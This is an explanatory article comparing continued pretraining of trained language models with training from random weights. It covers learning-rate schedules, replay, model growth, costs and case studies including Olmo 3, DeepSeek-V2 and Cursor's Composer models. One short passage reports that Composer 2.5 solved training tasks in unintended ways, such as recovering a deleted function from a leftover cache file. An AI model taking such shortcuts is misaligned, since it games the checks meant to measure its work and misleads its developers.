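# Continued pretraining or training from random weights: when each is justified, and what later training changes

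## What is the choice between continuing a trained model and starting from random weights?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every piece of text that could come next. It calculates these probabilities by multiplication and addition, using numbers called weights. Most models now in use have billions of them. Training adjusts the weights. A developer who wants a new model can start with random weights and do all of the training, or start with the weights of a model that somebody has already trained and continue training from there. The better choice depends on what the developer wants and on whether anyone still has to pay for the earlier training.

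### How training changes the weights

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 entries or more. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every entry. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text:

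L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here θ stands for all the weights, x_t for the token at position t, and N for the number of tokens. The loss at a position is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. A model with random weights spreads its probability more or less evenly, so with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens its loss starts near 11.8, the natural logarithm of 128,000.

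Gradient descent brings the loss down. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. The training program moves every weight a small step the other way, then takes the next batch of text and does it again:

θ_{k+1} = θ_k − η · ∇J(θ_k)

J is whatever loss the current phase of training uses, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. (Most developers use a refinement such as AdamW, which also keeps running averages of past gradients for every weight. Those averages are the optimiser state.)

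The learning rate usually changes during a training run. It starts near zero and rises during warm-up, because the first gradients from a fresh network are erratic and large steps could make training fail. After the peak, it falls slowly during decay so that the weights settle. By the end of training it is normally low, and continuing to train the finished model at that rate would change the weights very little.

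Random initialisation, or training from scratch, means that the developer draws the starting weights at random, typically from a narrow range around zero, and uses nothing from an earlier model. The weights are random because units with identical weights would get identical gradients and stay identical. The alternative is to start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights at some point in training, sometimes with the optimiser state. Some developers publish checkpoints from the middle of a run as well as the end. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026) announced five small models with both kinds of checkpoint.

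The update rule is the same whether training continues from a trained model or starts from random weights. The two differ in their starting weights and in whatever a sensible developer then changes about the data and the learning rate.

### The usual sequence

Developers put a model through several phases of this, one after another. Few of them publish the amounts. An exception is Olmo 3, a family of models from Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit), which released its data, code and intermediate checkpoints along with the final weights. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give the settings for each phase. These are the ones for the version with seven billion weights that writes out its reasoning before it answers:

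| Phase | Training material | Amount | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic papers, code | 5.93 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Midtraining | Selected text, with much mathematics, code and question answering | 100 billion tokens | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with midtraining data | 50 billion tokens | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Instruction tuning | About 2.3 million requests with reasoning and answers | 45.4 billion tokens | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
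| Preference optimisation | Pairs of answers, one better and one worse | 150,000 pairs | 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own answers to a pool of 104,869 prompts | About 717,000 answers, over 7 billion tokens | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

Pretraining is the first and largest phase, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a broad body of text. For this model it took about 1.4 million updates. Midtraining uses the same loss on more carefully selected data. The long-context phase, which some people count as part of midtraining, raises the length of the training sequences from 8,192 tokens to 65,536. These phases produce the base model, which continues text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

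Everything after that is post-training. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, is still next-token training, but on example requests and answers. Preference optimisation raises the probability of answers judged better and lowers that of answers judged worse. For Olmo 3, the better answers came from a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family and the worse ones from a very small model in the same family. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers (eight per prompt for Olmo 3), and a checker scores them, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known one or by running code against tests. The update then raises the probability of answers that scored above the average for their prompt and lowers that of the others.

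Pretraining accounts for about 97 per cent of the training tokens in one model, but the proportions vary. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that SmolLM3, an open model from Hugging Face, had 8 trillion tokens of pretraining, 3.2 trillion of midtraining and 37.5 billion of post-training. The midtraining figure is so large partly because it includes everything after the first stage of next-token training, some of which another developer might well have called pretraining. Post-training is a tiny share of the tokens in both models.

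The number of tokens in a training phase is a poor guide to how much the phase changes the model, though. The larger Olmo 3, with 32 billion weights, averaged 48.4 on a group of mathematics benchmarks after pretraining. Ai2 then ran midtraining twice, on 100 billion tokens each time, and averaged the two sets of weights, which raised the score to 69.7. The long-context phase lowered it to 61.4. This is a small case of forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities while training on new data.

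Token counts are also a poor guide to how much compute training takes. Reinforcement learning on the seven-billion-parameter model took about fifteen days on 72 GPUs, or some 26,000 GPU-hours. That is about an eighth of the GPU-hours pretraining took, for roughly a thousandth of the tokens. Reinforcement learning took so much compute per token because generating the answers used fourteen times as much as learning from them. Better software later cut the GPU-hours by around three quarters.

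Whether these phases are separate is disputed. The midtraining data for Olmo 3 suggests why, since it already contained instructions and worked reasoning.

### What starting from a checkpoint covers

Every phase in the table after the first starts from a checkpoint. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) likewise defines training as a sequence of phases, each starting from the weights produced by the one before. So a developer who downloads a model and trains it further is doing what the original developer did several times.

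The terms for further training of an existing model overlap. Fine-tuning is the loosest term, and usually means further training on a fairly small and specialised dataset. Instruction tuning is one kind. Continued pretraining is further next-token training of a pretrained model on a large body of new text. Midtraining comes between pretraining and post-training, and the distinction between it and continued pretraining is not fixed. In *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe midtraining as keeping a share of the pretraining data and carrying on from the pretraining learning rate, while continued pretraining adds new material without regard to either. Liu and colleagues treat continued pretraining as the extreme case of midtraining, with no general data.

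These categories overlap in practice. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3.2 on 200 billion more tokens at a constant learning rate and then on 20 billion at a falling one. They call this midtraining, even though Meta had already finished the model. They define midtraining by quantity, as training that uses more data and compute than post-training but less than pretraining.

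It seems better to ask how many tokens any such run used, how much the new text differs from the old, and how much of the old text the developer kept in the mix. Mixing in old text, called replay, protects old abilities. Tu and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3, whose developers gave new datasets a weight of 30 per cent and the usual pretraining mix the other 70.

### Three different questions

"Should we start from scratch?" can mean at least three things, and a good answer to one may be a bad answer to another.

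The choice can be about which route reaches a given quality with less money or compute. Experiments have measured savings from starting with a trained model, but the size of the savings depends heavily on what is included in the total, as the example at the end of this section shows.

The choice can also be about which approach gives the better final model, regardless of cost. Liu and colleagues found that the order of training data matters, at least in small models. They pretrained networks of 70 million to 1 billion weights on 128 billion tokens and varied when specialised data was introduced. In two of the smaller sizes, they compared mixing in 20 per cent code from 12.6 billion tokens onward with switching to only code at 83 billion. The early mix gave lower loss on a later coding task and less forgetting of general text. If both runs went to the full 128 billion tokens, the late switch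 involved about twice as much code and still did worse. That comparison changes both the timing and the share of code, so it can't separate their effects. But when the researchers varied each, they found that code introduced late worked best in small proportions, which suggests that a larger share can't make up for a late start.

The worry is loss of plasticity, a trained network's reduced ability to learn new things compared with one starting from random weights. It may be worse in an overtrained model, one trained on far more tokens than would be optimal for its size if only training compute mattered.

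An inherited weakness can also stay hidden until a later phase. Wang and colleagues gave a Llama model and a Qwen model of the same size the same reinforcement learning. Qwen improved steadily, while Llama gained little and began repeating itself until it hit the length limit. They attributed the difference to pretraining, though neither company had fully published the details of its own. More training from the same Llama checkpoint was enough to fix the problem. After the extra 220 billion tokens and another round of reinforcement learning, the Llama models performed about as well as Qwen2.5 models of the same size.

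The choice can also be about control over what the model knows and how it behaves. Starting from random weights lets a developer choose all the training data. A developer who starts from a checkpoint inherits the effects of every document it was trained on, including unwanted effects, and often cannot inspect those documents. Later training can also change a model's knowledge and behavior. One method is synthetic document training, which is next-token training on machine-written articles, stories or reports meant to change what a model believes or how it behaves. Experiments are needed to determine how deep such changes go.

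Starting from random weights doesn't guarantee independence from other companies' models, either, because a model can inherit traits from them through its training data. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 from scratch, but other companies' models wrote much of its post-training data. Ettinger and colleagues therefore had to filter out answers that mentioned other developers, as well as reasoning that contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values.

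### Counting the first model, or not

At the price Ettinger and colleagues use, $2 for an hour of one H100 GPU, pretraining the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 5.93 trillion tokens costs about $428,000, and midtraining it on a further 100 billion tokens costs about $6,500. These estimates use the published speeds of 7,700 tokens per second on each GPU for pretraining, which comes to about 214,000 GPU-hours, and 8,500 for midtraining.

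Suppose a developer wants a model of this size for scientific work. They could continue from the pretrained checkpoint with 100 billion tokens of scientific text, or start from random weights with a data mix chosen for the purpose. If starting from random weights took 3 trillion tokens (an invented number) to produce an equally good model, that training run would cost about $216,000.

| How the first model's training counts | Continue from the checkpoint | Start from random weights |
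|---|---|---|
| Already paid for | $6,500 | $216,000 |
| Counted in full | $434,500 | $216,000 |
| Shared among ten models built on it | $49,300 | $216,000 |

On the first line, continuing costs about 1/33 as much as starting from random weights, and on the second it costs twice as much, even though the models and their training are the same on both lines.

Continuing is cheaper when P/n + C < S, where P is the cost of the first model, n is the number of later models that share it, C is the cost of continuing, and S is the cost of training an equally good model from scratch. With these numbers, continuing costs slightly more per model than training from scratch if two models share the checkpoint ($220,500 against $216,000), but less if three do.

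Actual costs are higher because runs crash and developers try several settings. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, or $2.75 million at the same GPU price. Ai2 spent about nine of those days on post-training, repeating phases to find good learning rates. The total excludes most of the cost of developing the training recipe, which Ai2 did on smaller models.

The right line of the table depends on who is using it. The first line is correct for a developer who downloads open weights, because someone else paid the $428,000. It is also correct for a laboratory that trained the checkpoint last year, because that money is already spent. A laboratory that has yet to train anything should use the second or third line, depending on how many models it realistically expects to build on its first model. A researcher who wants to know whether one training method is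 more efficient than another has to count all the training, including the 5.93 trillion tokens used to produce the checkpoint.

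## How is a trained model trained further, and how far has this been taken?

A developer who continues training a model has to choose a checkpoint, raise the learning rate again, lower it, and decide how much old text to mix with the new. Suppose the developer has trained a model of about 400 million weights on 300 billion tokens, with a learning rate that peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁴ and ended at 3 × 10⁻⁵, and another 300 billion tokens become available.

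The developer loads the final weights and starts the optimiser state afresh, since publishers of open models often leave it out. Over the first 1 per cent of the new run, about 3 billion tokens, the learning rate climbs back to 3 × 10⁻⁴. This is re-warming. The rate then falls along half a cosine wave, the usual shape in pretraining:

η = η_min + ½ · (η_max − η_min) · (1 + cos(π · s))

Here s goes from 0 at the peak to 1 at the end of the run, so the learning rate is 1.65 × 10⁻⁴ at s = 0.5. A fixed share of every batch comes from the original training data.

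The recipe comes from two papers by overlapping groups of researchers. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (Gupta, Thérien and colleagues, 2023) studied the learning rate. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024) added replay and compared the result with full retraining.

### Why the learning rate has to go up and come down again

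Gupta and colleagues took Pythia 410M, a small open model trained on 300 billion tokens of a dataset called the Pile, and trained it further on 297 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English dataset from similar sources. They did not replay any data from the Pile. Every run that raised the learning rate again and then decayed it ended with a lower loss on SlimPajama than a model trained on SlimPajama from random weights.

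Gupta and colleagues also tried holding the learning rate constant instead of re-warming it. This gave the best results on SlimPajama for the first 100 billion tokens. Then it fell behind, and after 200 billion tokens even the model trained from random weights was doing better. So re-warming helps in long runs, but a developer with only a few billion tokens of new text might do better without it. They suggest a constant rate and an early stop as a way to adapt a model with little compute while keeping most of what it had learned.

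Decaying the learning rate after its peak also matters. When Ibrahim and colleagues raised the rate to 3 × 10⁻⁴ and left it there, the model ended with a higher loss on the new text than models whose rate was lowered again. A higher peak makes the model learn more of the new text but forget more of the old. The length of the warm-up hardly matters. Jumping straight to the peak rate causes a brief spike in loss, but after 50 billion tokens the researchers saw little difference between warm-ups of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 per cent.

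Re-warming does some damage even when the training data stays the same. Ibrahim and colleagues re-warmed a model and kept training it on the Pile, the same dataset as before. Its loss on the Pile rose by up to 0.1 and was slow to recover. When they trained on SlimPajama instead, the loss on the Pile rose by 0.35. Some of what looks like forgetting therefore comes from the large steps rather than the new data.

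### Replay

Large steps on unfamiliar text can do much worse than that. Ganguli (2026), in *TFGN*, gives an extreme example, in which a network trained on prose and then on Python, without replay, continued a sentence about the history of artificial intelligence with Python code. (That network had started from random weights and seen only half a billion tokens of each, so a properly pretrained model would probably hold out longer.)

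Ibrahim and colleagues measured how much replay prevents this. They pretrained models on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, then continued training them on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama or 200 billion of German web text. Replayed text took the place of new text, so the runs didn't get longer. With 25 per cent replay, for instance, the German run had 150 billion tokens of German and 50 billion of the Pile. For comparison, they trained models from random weights on the Pile and the new dataset together.

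| Model size | New text | Training | Final loss on the Pile | Final loss on the new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 million | SlimPajama | Continued, no replay | 2.44 | 2.50 |
| 405 million | SlimPajama | Continued, 5% replay | 2.23 | 2.51 |
| 405 million | SlimPajama | Full retraining | 2.17 | 2.53 |
| 405 million | German | Continued, no replay | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 405 million | German | Continued, 1% replay | 2.83 | 1.12 |
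| 405 million | German | Continued, 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 405 million | German | Full retraining | 2.26 | 1.25 |
| 10 billion | SlimPajama | Continued, no replay | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 10 billion | SlimPajama | Continued, 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 |
| 10 billion | SlimPajama | Full retraining | 1.72 | 2.02 |

The small model's loss on the Pile was 2.17 before the German run. Without replay it rose to 3.56, so the typical probability of the right token fell from about one in nine to one in 35. Replaying 1 per cent prevented more than half of that rise and barely worsened performance on German.

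The main result is that continued pretraining with replay matches, or very nearly matches, full retraining on the average of the English and German losses. But the model with 25 per cent replay is better at German than the retrained model and worse at English, probably because all its German came late, when the learning rate was falling for the last time.

The continued and retrained 10-billion-parameter models also had similar average scores on a set of English benchmarks, at 47.7 and 48.0 per cent respectively. However, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects where guessing scores 25 per cent, the continued model scored 28.8 and the retrained one 37.8. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that their limited training data explains the gap, and they point to a later run by other researchers in which MMLU scores rose during continued pretraining with 60 per cent replay. That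 is some reassurance, but a rise within one run is a weaker test than a comparison with full retraining. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained each model only once, so small differences in these scores may be noise.

Developers need more replay when the new text differs more from the old. Ibrahim and colleagues chose 5 per cent for English and 25 per cent for German. They suggest using short trial runs to choose the share, since differences between replay shares appear early. Developers of larger models have tended to use more replay, as in the 60 per cent run and Meta's trials of new datasets for Llama 3.

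All this assumes that the developer has the old text, which someone who downloads open weights often doesn't have. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest having the model write its own replay text, but they did not test this.

### Schedules that leave the model ready for more

If re-warming the learning rate does damage, a developer who expects to continue training a model later would like to avoid the decay that makes re-warming necessary. Loading an earlier checkpoint doesn't solve this. Gupta and colleagues tried two checkpoints from earlier in Pythia's training, which had missed a good part of the pretraining, and both did worse on SlimPajama than the last one.

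The alternative is a schedule with a long flat stretch. Ibrahim and colleagues call it an infinite learning rate schedule. The rate warms up once, cools to a moderate constant value, and stays there for as long as there is data. When the developer wants a finished model, they save a checkpoint and then bring the rate down quickly:

η = η_const · (η_min / η_const)^s

The developer releases the copy saved after the learning rate decays, but continues training from the copy saved just before the decay when new text arrives. That earlier copy has missed only a short final stretch of training, and training can resume without re-warming the learning rate. Unlike a cosine schedule, this approach doesn't require the developer to decide in advance how many tokens the run will last.

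In their own tests on models of 405 million weights, this worked about as well as repeated cosine decay, but all the text came from one dataset. Singh, Janson and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cosine Decay*, tried it on a harder sequence. They trained a model of 570 million weights on 100 billion tokens of English web text, then 100 billion of code, then 100 billion of German. After the code phase, they tested it on English benchmarks:

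| Schedule | Average score, no replay | Average score, 50% replay |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated cosine decay | 38.6 | 46.4 |
| Infinite schedule, constant rate 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 40.1 | 46.4 |
| Infinite schedule, constant rate 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 39.3 | 46.8 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that developers should adopt the infinite schedule as standard, but their results support a weaker claim. The schedule gains 0 to 1.5 points, while replay gains 6 to 8 points whatever the schedule. They also describe the infinite schedule as better at adapting to German, based on a difference of only 0.01 points (28.10 per cent against 28.09). The best argument for the infinite schedule is convenience, which is a good reason to use it if a laboratory plans to update its model every few months.

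### Changing the tokenizer, the context length or the size

So far the training text has changed while the network has stayed the same. A developer may also want to change the network, and can alter several of its parts without discarding the trained weights.

Changing the tokenizer is awkward because each token in the vocabulary has its own row of weights where text enters the network, and in many models another where predictions come out. Adding tokens for a new language therefore means adding rows. These can start with random values, but developers often average the rows of the smaller pieces into which the old tokenizer would have split the same word. The rest of the network keeps its weights and has to learn to use the new rows. Losses before and after such a change are not comparable, since the same passage now has a different number of tokens. Ibrahim and colleagues kept a tokenizer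 made for the Pile even when they trained on German, and warn that this could become the main bottleneck for text that differs more from the original data. Singh and colleagues avoided the problem by using Llama 3's tokenizer, whose 128,000 entries already cover code and German reasonably well.

Context length is easier to extend. Most current models represent a token's position by rotating some of the numbers inside the network by an angle that grows with the position. Slowing the rotation brings distant positions into the range of angles covered in earlier training, and a fairly short run on long documents trains the model to use those positions. Developers leave this until late because long sequences require much more computation. Attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to each other, ordinarily compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a sequence eight times as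 long needs about 64 times as many comparisons, or eight times as many per token.

Making a trained network bigger takes more care, because new random weights in the middle of it would scramble its output. The usual method is to add weights so that the larger network at first computes exactly what the smaller one did.

To widen a layer, a developer can copy one of its units. If the unit's output h feeds the next layer through a weight w, each of the two copies gets the weight w/2, so their combined contribution is still w · h. The developer also adds a little noise, because exact copies would stay identical throughout training.

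The developer deepens the network by inserting extra layers, often copies of existing ones. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, each layer adds its result, f(x), to its input, x. If the last weights inside a new layer start at zero, f(x) is zero and the layer passes x through unchanged until training adjusts those weights. Copying layers without zeroing these weights also works, but the model gets worse at first and needs training to recover.

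A third kind of growth turns a dense network into a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. The developer replaces a block F with, say, eight copies and adds a small router with random weights, which picks two copies for each token and mixes their outputs in proportions g₁ and g₂. If the proportions add up to one, g₁F(x) + g₂F(x) = F(x), so the network's output is initially unchanged. During further training, the router sends different tokens to different copies, so their weights diverge. That part of the network now has eight times the weights and needs about twice the computation per token.

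A larger model that starts out equal to the old one may not learn as well as a network that had its full size from the start. Ibrahim and colleagues left growth and new tokenizers to future work. They mention LLaMA Pro, a method that adds new layers and trains only those, so that nothing stored in the old weights is lost. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) survey such methods in *Beyond Static Models*. They find that freezing the old weights preserves old knowledge well but makes it harder for old and new knowledge to reinforce each other. They judge that freezing suits fine-tuning best and that replay remains competitive for continued pretraining.

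### Six trillion more tokens

The Montreal experiments went up to 10 billion weights and 300 billion new tokens. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, went much further with its own DeepSeek-V2. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the company trained that model on another 6 trillion tokens to improve its programming. That is slightly more than the entire pretraining of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3. DeepSeek started from a checkpoint saved before the learning-rate decay, replayed 30 per cent of old data, and decayed the rate at the end. The model became much better at writing code and kept most of its ability in ordinary language.

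This shows that the recipe also works at twenty times the token count and in a mixture-of-experts model. It doesn't show whether retraining from random weights would have done better, because the evidence is a comparison with the model DeepSeek started from. Hardly anyone pays to train a second model from random weights for comparison at this scale.

### Composer 2 and 2.5

Cursor, the company behind the code editor of the same name, built Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Composer 2 is a coding agent, released in March 2026. Moonshot had itself made Kimi K2.5 by continuing to train an earlier model. Kimi K2.5 is a mixture of experts with 1.04 trillion weights, and it uses 32 billion of them for each token. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor chose it based on its loss on Cursor's own code, its knowledge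 of programming, its ability to keep track of a program's state, and how much it would cost to run.

Cursor did its continued pretraining in three parts. It spent most of the compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens, using a data mix that was mostly code. It then trained for a shorter phase on sequences of 256,000 tokens, and finished with a brief round of instruction tuning on coding tasks. Partway through, Cursor added new layers with random weights to the model. These layers predict several tokens ahead so that the finished model can generate text faster. Cursor trained them to match the main network's predictions.

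Cursor then trained the model with reinforcement learning on programming tasks in simulated Cursor sessions, with the same tools that customers have. It rewarded good style and communication as well as working code, and added more rewards to discourage bad habits as they appeared, such as leaving long trains of thought in code comments. During this phase, both the model's average attempt and the best of its several attempts improved.

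Cursor also tested whether continued pretraining was worth doing when reinforcement learning would follow anyway. It gave three copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, different amounts of continued pretraining (small, medium and large). Each copy then had the same small round of instruction tuning and the same reinforcement learning. The lower a copy's loss on Cursor's code before reinforcement learning, the higher its reward after a fixed number of steps. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes this as better base knowledge "reliably translating into a better agent". Three copies of one model are limited evidence for such a general claim, and the test doesn't show whether the copies with less pretraining would have caught up given more steps. But because Cursor varied only the amount of continued pretraining, this is better evidence than a comparison between models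 from different companies.

On CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor's own engineers, Composer 2 scored 61.3 per cent and Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0. Outside benchmarks show smaller gains. In Cursor's tests, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, and from 65.1 to 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which consists of bug reports from public projects. Moonshot, using its own set-up, reports 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, and by that figure the gain would be only 0.7 points. So the extra training helped most on the kind of work Cursor had trained for. These scores compare only the models before and after all the extra training, so they can't separate the effect of continued pretraining from that of reinforcement learning.

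Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said the Kimi base accounted for roughly a quarter of the final model's training compute, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Cursor's own training would then have used about three times as much compute as training the base did. Much of that went to reinforcement learning, which uses a lot of compute per token, so the ratio is a poor guide to how much code the model was trained on.

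Composer 2.5 used the same Kimi checkpoint and broadly the same recipe as Composer 2, but with more training. Build Fast with AI, a training company, says 85 per cent of the compute was spent after the base model. If both figures count the base in the same way, Cursor spent nearly twice as much of its own compute on Composer 2.5 as on Composer 2. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says some of that compute went into training on 25 times as many synthetic tasks, such as rebuilding a feature that Cursor had removed from a working program. The model solved some tasks in ways Cursor had not intended. In one case, it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file.

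Cursor also found a way to correct single mistakes in a very long attempt, where one bad step hardly affects the final reward. It inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and sees how the model's probabilities change. It then trains the model to give those new probabilities without the hint.

Composer 2.5 came close to the best general models of the time on coding tasks. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that it scored 63 on a coding index in independent tests by Artificial Analysis, behind GPT-5.5 at 65 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 67, each in its own company's software and at a high reasoning setting. Tasks cost an average of $0.44 with Composer 2.5 in its fast mode and $4.14 with Claude at its highest setting.

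When Cursor introduced Composer 2.5, it announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute, rather than building on Kimi again. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, and *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) describes it as the first model SpaceXAI trained with Cursor. Cursor didn't give a reason in its announcement for starting from random weights. One plausible reason is size, since a much larger network can't simply load Kimi's weights, and a company with that much compute has less need for a base model that someone else paid to train.

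## How much training does a trained starting point save?

A trained starting point can save text, computation or both. Measuring the saving requires training a second model of the same size from random weights. DeepSeek and Cursor compared their continued models only with the models they had started from, so the evidence on the saving comes from smaller experiments.

### Effective data transferred

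Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much training text pretraining saves. They pretrained networks of many sizes on 24 billion characters of ordinary prose, then trained them on Python code. They also trained networks of the same sizes on Python from random weights. If a pretrained network needs D_F characters of Python to reach a given loss, and one trained from random weights needs D_F + D_T, then D_T is the amount of Python that pretraining on prose saved. They call this amount the effective data transferred.

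As long as Python was scarce, one formula fitted the results across four orders of magnitude in model size and three in the amount of Python:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

N is the number of weights, excluding those that represent the vocabulary and positions. For models pretrained on prose, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. For models pretrained on half prose and half code in other programming languages, k is 210,000, α is 0.096 and β is unchanged. A smaller α means the old and new text are closer.

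For a pretrained network of 40 million weights finetuned on 300,000 characters of Python, about the length of a short novel, D_F^α is 9.7 and N^β is 774, so D_T is 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or about 142 million characters. A fresh network would need roughly 475 times as much Python as the pretrained one had. Hernandez and colleagues read a factor of about 1,000 off their graph for the same case, so the formula is accurate only to within a factor of about two. With code in the pretraining mix, the formula gives a factor of about 1,800.

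The multiplier falls quickly as the new dataset grows. Ten times as much Python raises D_T by only half, which lowers the multiplier from 475 to 72. Making the network ten times larger multiplies D_T by 2.4, about the same gain as from a hundred times as much Python. This is why, with a fixed amount of Python, pretrained networks kept improving as they got larger, while networks trained from random weights stopped improving.

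When data is scarce, more computation can't replace pretraining. A fresh network trained on 300,000 characters of Python will not match the pretrained one however long it trains, because it runs out of new data and starts to memorise what it has. If the other 142 million characters don't exist, continued pretraining is the only way to reach the pretrained network's loss at that size.

The formula applies only while the new dataset is less than a tenth of what the network would need to get within 1 per cent of its best possible performance. With far more data, the smallest networks did better when trained from random weights. The formula also has no term for the amount of pretraining. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) adds one by fitting the loss as a function of pretraining steps and the amount of fine-tuning data.

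### When there are billions of tokens of new text

A developer who wants a model in another major language usually has plenty of text, and the saving is much smaller. In *Breaking Language Barriers*, Zheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained networks of 40 sizes, from about 50 million to 5.5 billion weights, on English and then on Chinese, and another set on Chinese from random weights. Both sets used 20 tokens of Chinese per weight and the same learning-rate schedule. The continued models needed 25 to 50 per cent fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

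At the largest size, the continued model needed 70 billion tokens to reach the loss that the model trained from random weights reached after 110 billion, a saving of 36 per cent. The true saving may be larger, because the continued model's learning rate was still about a third of its peak at 70 billion tokens, and a run planned to stop there would probably have ended with a lower loss.

Zheng and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss, with D now standing for tokens of Chinese:

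Fresh: L = 1.55 + 420/N^0.40 + 719.5/D^0.30

Continued: L = 1.55 + 420/N^0.40 + 433.3/(D^0.20 · N^0.08)

The smaller exponent on D means the continued model's lead shrinks as training goes on, and the extra N means larger models keep more of it. It would not be safe to predict actual runs from these constants, though.

The 5.5-billion-weight model trained from random weights was predicted to overtake the continued model after about 10 billion tokens, but in the experiment the continued model still had a clear lead at 70 billion.

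The benefit also depends on how close the languages are. Zheng and colleagues continued training one English model of 1.4 billion weights in French, Russian and Chinese, and French gained the most.

A comparison in Portuguese gives a similar result but is harder to interpret. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) took TinyLlama, a small English model trained on a trillion tokens, and continued training it on 120 billion tokens of Portuguese. The resulting model, Curió 1.1B, outperformed Tucano 1.1B, a model of similar size that another team had trained on Portuguese from scratch. Almeida and colleagues attribute the advantage to the earlier English training. But the two models were trained on different Portuguese datasets, and better filtering could account for some of the difference.

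### Unequal tuning

Even with the same text, a comparison can be unfair if the settings suit only one of the two starting points. Peña and Herbold (2026) show how much this can matter in *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*. They collected 18.5 billion tokens of text that programmers write about code, such as bug reports and Stack Overflow posts, and removed the code itself. They then trained twelve kinds of model on this text from both starting points, under two budgets. The first gave every model 3.3 billion tokens. The second gave every model 6 × 10¹⁸ operations of computation, so larger models got fewer tokens, based on the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token.

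The scores below are averages over 20 software-engineering tasks, in per cent, after fine-tuning on each task. (The RoBERTa models fill in masked words instead of predicting the next token.)

| Model | As published | Continued, 3.3bn tokens | From scratch, 3.3bn tokens | Tokens at equal compute | Continued, equal compute | From scratch, equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa base, 125 million weights | 71.1 | 72.9 | 70.5 | 11.7bn | 73.5 | 73.3 |
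| GPT-2 small, 124 million | 73.4 | 73.8 | 71.7 | 11.8bn | 74.7 | 72.0 |
| RoBERTa large, 355 million | 57.4 | 66.8 | 20.8 | 3.3bn | 66.8 | 20.8 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.6 billion | 75.5 | 74.6 | 70.8 | 0.68bn | 74.6 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 3.2 billion | 74.6 | 74.4 | 66.5 | 0.36bn | 75.2 | 64.8 |

After training on 3.3 billion tokens each, the continued models scored on average 1.5 points above the published ones, while the models trained from random weights scored 9.4 points below. Peña and Herbold conclude that reuse is clearly better. But two of the twelve models trained from random weights, RoBERTa large and BERT large, scored only about 21, which suggests their training failed. Without those two sizes, the gap between continuing and starting from random weights falls from about 11 points to under 4.

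The learning rate is the likely cause. It peaked at 1 × 10⁻⁵ in every run, a thirtieth of the rate Ai2 used to pretrain Olmo 3. That is reasonable for adjusting a trained model but very low for training from random weights. Peña and Herbold chose shared settings to keep the runs comparable, and they warn that the settings are a compromise. Their result is therefore good evidence that a small training budget achieves more when it starts from a trained model, but weak evidence of how much more. The table also shows that the largest models gained almost nothing from continued pretraining. For those models, fine-tuning the published model directly took the least compute.

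Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*, tuned learning rates separately for pretrained models and models trained from random weights. The models trained from random weights made little progress at the rates that suited pretrained models, so they were given rates about four to six times higher. Even with this adjustment, starting from a pretrained model saved a very large amount of training.

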